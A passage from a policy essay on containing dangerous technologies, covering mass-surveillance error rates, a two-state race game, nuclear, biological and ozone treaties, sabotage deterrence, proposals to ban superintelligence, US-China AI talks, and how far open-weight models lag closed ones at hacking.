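Bostrom predicts that once attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. A single round of screening could reach this ratio only if it flagged no more than one innocent person in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example. He also mentions jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. The people flagged in the example would not meet that standard, because only one in a thousand of them is a plotter.

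A flag need not lead straight to prison, and a second check would help. In one version of the Panopticon, the system shows each suspicious feed, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passes it to the authorities if at least 10 of them think it needs investigating. Suppose this check never clears a real plotter. If each citizen independently misjudges an innocent feed 5 per cent of the time, about 226,000 of the 8 million innocent people remain under suspicion, or 28 for each plotter. If each misjudges it 10 per cent of the time, 4.4 million remain, or about 550 for each plotter. The citizens' errors would probably not be independent, however, because someone mixing chemicals for a harmless hobby may look suspicious to all 100 of them.

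The 8 missed plotters may matter more than the false alarms. Civilization would survive if each could destroy one city, though the losses would be terrible, but the system would have failed if each could release a pathogen that killed billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, the system could miss no more than about one in 76,000 on average. It would have to be that accurate with almost no past cases to learn from, because hardly anyone has ever tried to destroy a city alone.

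Narrower powers can make policing more accurate. If only 100,000 people had access to a dangerous machine and 10 of them were plotters, the same test would flag about 100 innocent people, or 10 for each plotter, because plotters would make up a larger share of the group. Bostrom suggests milder measures of this kind, such as barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. But officials would have to identify those individuals, which might itself require watching everyone. These measures also only help where the state can control access to the weapon.

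### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether a different kind of surveillance, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", could detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which he thinks would protect people only if everyone who built superintelligent AI had good intentions.

Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals with the enormous amount they know. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. He notes that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, without dividing the work among people with different motives, and without effective competition. He thinks changing this could prevent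 many of the worst abuses.

Nielsen admits that "beneficial" still has to be defined. He would include many kinds of privacy, freedom of action and the ability to develop most science and technology, but he does not say who would settle the details or what should happen when these goals conflict. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the system may read a virologist's unpublished notes. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where they are possible. Even a proof that software meets its specification can't stop a later government from changing the specification.

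The comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, so it is hard to see how much competition could help. Rival inspectors might still compete to find abuses in a single system, which would be worth trying on a small scale.

Bostrom's more specific idea is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that all five were corrupt would be one in 100,000. But a coup could capture all five at once, so if the chance of a coup were 1 per cent, the extra bodies could not bring the total risk below that. Requiring permission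 from every body also makes the system less reliable in an emergency. If each of the five had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, again independently, a justified request would fail about 23 per cent of the time.

### Captured regulators and permanent tyranny

A state can also misuse powers much narrower than these. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulators often depend on companies for technical knowledge and may hope to work for them later. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

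Regulatory capture can take two forms, with different effects on containment. Everyone is less safe when a regulator overlooks dangers to benefit the industry. A regulator can also favor large companies by writing rules that only they can afford to follow. This keeps out competitors, which is bad for customers but may make the technology easier to contain, since the state has fewer developers to watch. But the surviving companies become richer and more influential, and may later use that influence to get laxer rules.

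Capture is also possible when a regulator relies on one company for evidence about another. In the Fable case, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its own AI models. There is no evidence that Amazon acted improperly, but a government with its own expert evaluators could check such a warning itself.

The main danger of total surveillance and policing is tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that two weaknesses kept the worst regimes of the twentieth century from lasting. One was succession, since the successors of Stalin and Mao did not want to continue in the same way. The other was the example of richer and freer countries, which undermined belief in the system. Caplan thinks new technology could remove the first weakness, for instance by detecting disloyalty early or keeping a dictator alive much longer, and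 that a world government would remove the second.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He makes clear that these numbers are personal judgments, but the gap between them suggests that a surveillance state is much more dangerous when people have no other state to flee to or compare it with.

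Automation strengthens his argument. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 East Germans. A dictator who needs that many helpers has to keep them loyal. With one alarm per person per month, the Panopticon would need only one officer for every 1,800 people. If the software took over the officers' work too, a ruler would need hardly anyone's cooperation.

Bostrom calls the danger of keeping such a system in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people came to power. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic. This is possible, but the careful system could also help a panicked government,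 which would only have to remove the safeguards.

He also points out that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. A legislature could write that limit into law. Building it into the equipment would be much harder, because a camera that can record someone assembling a bomb can also record someone printing a leaflet.

### Can society keep up with the state?

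In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only in a corridor where the state is strong but people can organize well enough to control it. Outside this corridor, people live in fear of violence or under oppressive customs if the state is too weak, or under despotism if the state is strong and society is weak.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that staying in the corridor requires both sides to keep growing. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. They think the economist Friedrich Hayek overlooked this effect when he warned in the 1940s that a larger state would lead to serfdom. Sweden, for example, built a very large welfare state while unions, parties and voters remained strong enough to control it.

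By this standard, the EU's new powers are fairly safe. They come from a published law, they apply to companies, and the EU's highest court can review the fines. The order to Anthropic increased the government's power without obviously increasing the public's ability to check it. Congress could correct this by requiring each order to have written reasons, an expiry date and a quick appeal to a court.

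Their theory is limited as a guide to new technology because it provides no measurement that would warn people in advance that a country is leaving the corridor, though historians can usually tell afterwards whether it stayed. Society's power also grows slowly, and a government can install a surveillance system much faster than citizens can build new institutions to control it.

The theory is still a strong argument against the Panopticon. Inspecting an AI company leaves the public as free as before to protest, publish and vote the government out. But a system that watches everybody would let the government identify everyone at every opposition meeting, so the state would gain power by weakening the groups that are supposed to restrain it.

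## Changing relations between states

A country that controls its own firms, laboratories and police well can still be harmed by what another country allows, as Bostrom pointed out about pathogens. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of enforcing a ban on some dangerous machine, the chance that all of them enforced it would be only about 14 per cent.

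Some states would fail to enforce the ban because they were poor or badly run, and richer states could help them with money and training. A rival that breaks the ban on purpose to get ahead is a harder problem, because a state that keeps its own laboratories within limits can fall behind and still be exposed to the rival's accidents.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out. If either state races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each state's payoff. If both hold back, each gets 0. The table shows the expected payoffs for one of the states.

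| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, p = 0.05 | 0 | −15 |
| Race, p = 0.05 | 5 | −5 |
| Hold back, p = 0.2 | 0 | −30 |
| Race, p = 0.2 | −10 | −20 |

When p is 0.05, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other state holds back, racing yields 5 instead of 0, and if the other races, it yields −5 instead of −15. Both states therefore race and end up with −5, although both would have preferred 0, the result if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

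When p is 0.2, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing alone would cost it 10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. Unfortunately, so is mutual racing, since a state that holds back while its rival races loses 30 instead of 20. Everything depends on what each state expects of the other. If t is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is at least as good as racing when

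t ≥ 0.1 / p

A state must be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival if p = 0.2, but only 20 per cent confident if p = 0.5. If p is below 0.1, even complete confidence is not enough.

Inspection makes trust less necessary. Suppose inspectors discover a secret race with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up, so that the cheat gains no lead. The condition becomes

t ≥ 0.1(1 − d) / p

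If d is 0.8, the confidence a state needs at p = 0.2 falls from 50 to 10 per cent. At p = 0.05 the state needs 40 per cent confidence, so restraint becomes possible where trust alone could not have supported it. This does not require anyone to punish a state that cheats.

Each government acts on its own estimate of p. If one government's estimate is 0.05 and the other's is 0.2, then without inspections the first will race, and the second, expecting this, will race too. Persuading the less worried government can therefore matter as much as inspecting it.

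The game is also too simple, because p is unlikely to stay fixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them presents a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

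### Four ways to change the game

Each of the main proposals changes a different part of the game.

| Arrangement | Effect on the game | Closest historical test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty among sovereign states | Makes cheating easier to detect and restraint easier to trust | The nuclear, biological and ozone treaties | States can cheat or leave |
| International body that owns the dangerous activity | Takes the decision to race away from states | The Baruch Plan of 1946 | States have to give up control first |
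| Dominance by one power | Leaves only one player | The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Someone has to win the race |
| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | Makes it unlikely that a racer will collect the prize | Attacks on the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs | An attack may start a war |

### The plan to own the atom

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working.

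Baruch adapted the plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials, scientists and businessmen had written a few months earlier. They doubted that inspectors could control plants that states still ran. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so the inspectors would have had to judge each state's intentions. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, one run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

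The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. When a UN commission approved the plan in December 1946, the Soviet Union abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. Hatz writes that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

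The order of the steps was a large part of the difficulty. If the Soviet Union had handed over its mines and stopped its research first, and the Americans had then kept their bombs, the Soviet Union would have stayed behind for good. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have given up their lead over a rival whose weapons program was secret. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, in the middle of the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

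Governments at least discussed the plan, which is slightly encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously, between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. An AI disaster might have the same effect, but probably not for long.

Some people at the time preferred dominance. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design. Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, infers that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind.

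Dominance also requires a state to take the risk that restraint avoids. At p = 0.2, even a state that was certain to win the race should expect to lose 10 by entering it. The best argument for dominance is that the rival will race anyway, in which case racing is the lesser evil. A leader far enough ahead could also slow down near the end of the race, when the danger is greatest, but only if it knew that the end was near.

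### Three treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the great powers. The five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The four beyond the original five are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced that it was leaving.

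Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Many smaller countries gave up little by complying, because they had no use for a bomb or were already protected by a nuclear ally.

Violations are fairly easy to detect because few plants can make the material for a nuclear bomb. Inspectors keep accounts of this material and can test dust from a plant for traces of undeclared work. But the accounts covered only what states declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated wider powers to look for undeclared activity, which apply only in states that agree to them.

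The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of three states chosen to keep the treaty's official copies, yet within about two years of signing it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The full secret program employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

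A factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and the amounts involved are small, so satellites are little help in detecting cheating. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Compliance seemed a small sacrifice, since both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969. But Ken Alibek, a manager of the Soviet program who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. In the game, d and t were therefore both close to zero.

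The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked best. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and production of CFCs has almost ended. It helped that few companies made CFCs and that substitutes were available. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Poorer countries got more time to phase out CFCs and, from the early 1990s, money from a shared fund.

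Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. A year later, other measurements traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The violations had gone unnoticed for about six years, a delay the ozone layer could survive. A treaty against a technology that might cause a catastrophe within months would need much faster detection.

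### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust a treaty might threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a rival's superintelligence, an AI vastly more capable than people, would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so the state would disable the project before it was finished. States that expect this would have little reason to start such a project.

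*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and tampering with a model to destroying data centers or the chip supply chain. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. These precedents are not very reassuring. The targets could do little to retaliate in kind, and none of them gave up its program because of the threat, with North Korea succeeding in building a bomb.

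The United States or China could retaliate against sabotage. Suppose that sabotage always works but has a probability w of starting a war, that a race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and that either outcome means a loss of 100. A state that sees its rival racing has an expected loss of 100w if it attacks and 100p if it joins the race, so it will prefer to attack only when w is smaller than p. If leaders put p at 5 per cent and w at 10 per cent, they would rather race than attack, and their threat of sabotage would be a bluff.

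MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before any disaster has happened, based on its judgment that the work at a particular data center has become too dangerous. The two governments may disagree about what is too dangerous, or not know each other's threshold.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence and cooperation over racing, and points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides. But it warns that projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. States would then be left with the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

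Sabotage and treaties both require each side to see the other's projects clearly. But a government that fears sabotage has a reason to bury its data centers and hide its best work, both of which a treaty would require it to open to inspectors. Relying on threats now could therefore make a treaty harder to verify later.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories had very different politics and included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement did not specify how to enforce the ban.

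In an essay for Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He repeated the call in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

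Miotti thinks governments could verify a ban because advanced AI needs a large and unusually concentrated industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and Nvidia makes most of the best designs. Satellite images also show where the large data centers are.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that shows what inspectors might do. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. States would have to move any cluster larger than about 16 advanced chips into monitored facilities. A group with 16 hidden chips, each doing the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier, would take about five years to reach the training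 limit.

This borrows the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Hiding a cluster is already a violation, so inspectors do not have to work out whether it is meant for superintelligence or weather forecasts. This also avoids having to define superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen.

Cheating is harder to detect when a government does it. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the other 10,000 could do ten times the permitted training in a month. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. A state could hide that much power use in a large factory or a military base. Satellites would therefore be less useful than an accurate register of chips, which would have to include those already sold.

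Defenders of a ban can fairly reply that verification need not be perfect. In the game, an 80 per cent chance of detection was enough to make restraint reasonable between states with very little trust. Spies and whistleblowers would make detection more likely, as defectors eventually did in the Soviet case. But that result depends on the honest state being able to catch up, and it might have no chance to do so against a superintelligence. Miotti also expects better algorithms and chips to make monitoring much harder, perhaps impossible within a few years, so his proposal is most convincing as a way to gain time.

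He is less convincing when he says that no country has an interest in developing such a technology. That is true if the country's leaders think p is high. He also answers doubts about cooperation by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years later, and deterrence and the nuclear taboo may explain more of the record than the treaty does.

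Compliance would also cost far more than giving up CFCs did. The same chips run products that earn companies billions of dollars, and a cap on training would reduce the value of new ones. To lower the cost, the draft would let people keep using existing AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The actual negotiations are much more modest. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, in which the White House called the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and Beijing called it AI.

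The channel could be useful after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A quick message might stop an accident from becoming a war, though it would not make racing less attractive.

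A channel for reporting AI incidents between China and the United States will work only if both governments know when to use it. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the two countries' AI talks, suggested that the next round should settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents governments must report and how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to require human involvement in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military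 AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Monitoring would be very hard, because nobody can tell from a missile's flight whether an officer or a program chose the target. The rule could also fail even if everyone followed it, because an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is involved in the decision but decides little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

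On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. None of the commitments announced in Washington or Shenzhen limits how capable a model either country may build.

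The United States and China remain rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent says the best defense against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also says China is buying few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the industry that Miotti wants to monitor will no longer be almost entirely in friendly countries.

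Neither the United States nor China seems to believe that the probability of catastrophe is high. Trump has called AI "almost completely good". When Amodei and Altman published new calls for caution on 30 November, several Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a general slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee, said that development came before everything else, but he supported restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. The experts also favored working with the United States on safety.

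Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he believes America is ahead, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that America's lead is also an obstacle. An agreement that stopped AI at today's frontier would preserve that lead, and Beijing could object for the same reason Moscow did in 1946.

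Rival states can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and they could agree on that without giving up their own models.

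Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, found that states need a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it can expose sensitive information. Sharing AI tests may require similar trust, since a method for measuring how well a model can hack also reveals its developer's concerns.

Other countries have reason to be wary of any agreement between the two powers. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined help with trade limits. But it eventually held every country to the same ban, whereas a club of AI powers might keep the most valuable technology for itself. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that it lets the nuclear powers do this with nuclear weapons.

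### One authority for everyone

An international body that owned frontier AI would end the race between states, but it could also become the world government that Caplan fears. Baruch's proposed authority would have controlled uranium, whereas this body would own AI systems that might help whoever captured it to plan a coup or run a police force.

Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for new technologies, but accept that it would take away a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Acheson and Lilienthal's group partly addressed such concerns by proposing to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs and none would gain a decisive advantage. An AI authority could spread out its data centers in the same way, but this would be less effective because someone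 could steal a copy of the best model without seizing the building.

A treaty that only prohibits superintelligence is safer in this respect, because nobody would own the dangerous system. Its inspectors could be as weak as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has no army and cannot arrest anyone. An agency that weak is very unlikely to rule the world, but it may also be unable to stop a state from breaking the treaty. The IAEA could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and testing a bomb four years later.

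## Making society able to withstand dangerous technology

When inspectors fail to keep a dangerous technology from people who would misuse it, the damage depends on how well the rest of society has prepared. Some writers want to make this preparation the main policy because they expect the technology to spread whatever governments do. They would put less effort into stopping the spread and more into resilience, a society's ability to block, absorb and recover from harm.

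### Protection before danger

Bostrom set out part of this idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called it differential technological development. He thought that it was very hard to prevent an invention forever, but that governments and funders could influence which inventions came first. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

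Suppose a weapon arrives ten years before the defense against it, and each of those years carries a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one such attack over the ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If researchers finish the defense four years sooner and governments delay the weapon by three years, the gap shrinks to three years and the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

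It is often hard to tell which inventions are protective. A program that finds flaws in software protects people if the manufacturer runs it first, but it can help a thief who gets to it sooner. For tools like this, who gets access first matters more than the order in which technologies are invented.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political condition in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, favors technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free societies do best where defense is easy. Where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. He objects to Bostrom's freedom tags partly because the central authority may be the source of the danger. The authority can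 also be wrong, and he criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them when they happen, or remedy the damage afterwards. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows. The same three stages apply to other dangerous technologies.

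| Stage | AI-assisted hacking | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecute attackers | Screen DNA orders | Deter an attack |
| Defend | Fix flaws in software | Filter air, wear masks, vaccinate | Intercept missiles |
| Remedy | Restore systems from backups | Treat the sick | Shelter and feed survivors |

The stages' effects multiply, so if each of the three halves the risk, an eighth of the expected harm remains. But if cheaper models gave 20 times as many people the means to attack, expected harm would still be two and a half times its original level.

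In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for resilience. They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent most misuse. A marketer and a fraudster can both ask for a persuasive email, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely more on defenses such as email filters.

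The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium gave it a physical chokepoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as organizations learn to use it safely. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but criminals don't have to be so careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that ransomware gangs, unlike hospitals, can change their tactics in a week. Slow adoption could therefore leave defenders further behind.

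Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, takes a position between the two sides. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. Export controls on chips therefore cannot indefinitely keep terrorists from getting a model good enough to help them make smallpox. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little.

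Her alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between a clear warning of what attackers will be able to do with AI and the time when they can do it. If W is the warning before the best closed model gains an ability, and L is the lag before an openly downloadable model matches it, defenders who need a time T will be ready if

T ≤ W + L

Toner's list of uses for the buffer includes training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building better tools against hackers, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery, and much of this work doesn't require AI.

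### How long the buffer lasts

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines many tests of general ability.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier.

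The apparent narrowing may not be a trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make Epoch's four months nearly eight. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which the best open model of the time was far behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

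The gap is small in other tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, describes trials by the evaluation company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins and a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek's.

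A reasonable estimate of open models' lag in hacking is therefore between four and eight months. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, and the lag in biology could be quite different. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. If open models needed only a year to catch up in biology, that buffer may already be over.

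### Repairing software

Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). That is well within a four-month buffer, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest half took. If companies patched at a constant rate with this median, 14 per cent would still be exposed after four months and about 3 per cent after seven. The real figures are probably higher, since some old equipment never gets an update.

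The buffer also does not protect against an attacker who already has a good enough model and is waiting for the next patch. An expert can tell from a patch where the flaw was. Axios quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. If companies patched at the same constant rate, fewer than one in a hundred would have done so by then.

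AI has made it much easier to build exploits from security patches. Anthropic gave 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser to its Mythos Preview model, which built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. Selected companies got access to Mythos in April 2026. That summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said no open model was close to it at producing exploits, as reported in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had built exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The buffer between selected companies getting this ability and its appearance in an open model was about six months.

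Defenders still have a good reason for long-term optimism, which is that a program contains a finite number of flaws. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each independently find a share s of them. The number that only the attackers know about is

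100 × s × (1 − s)

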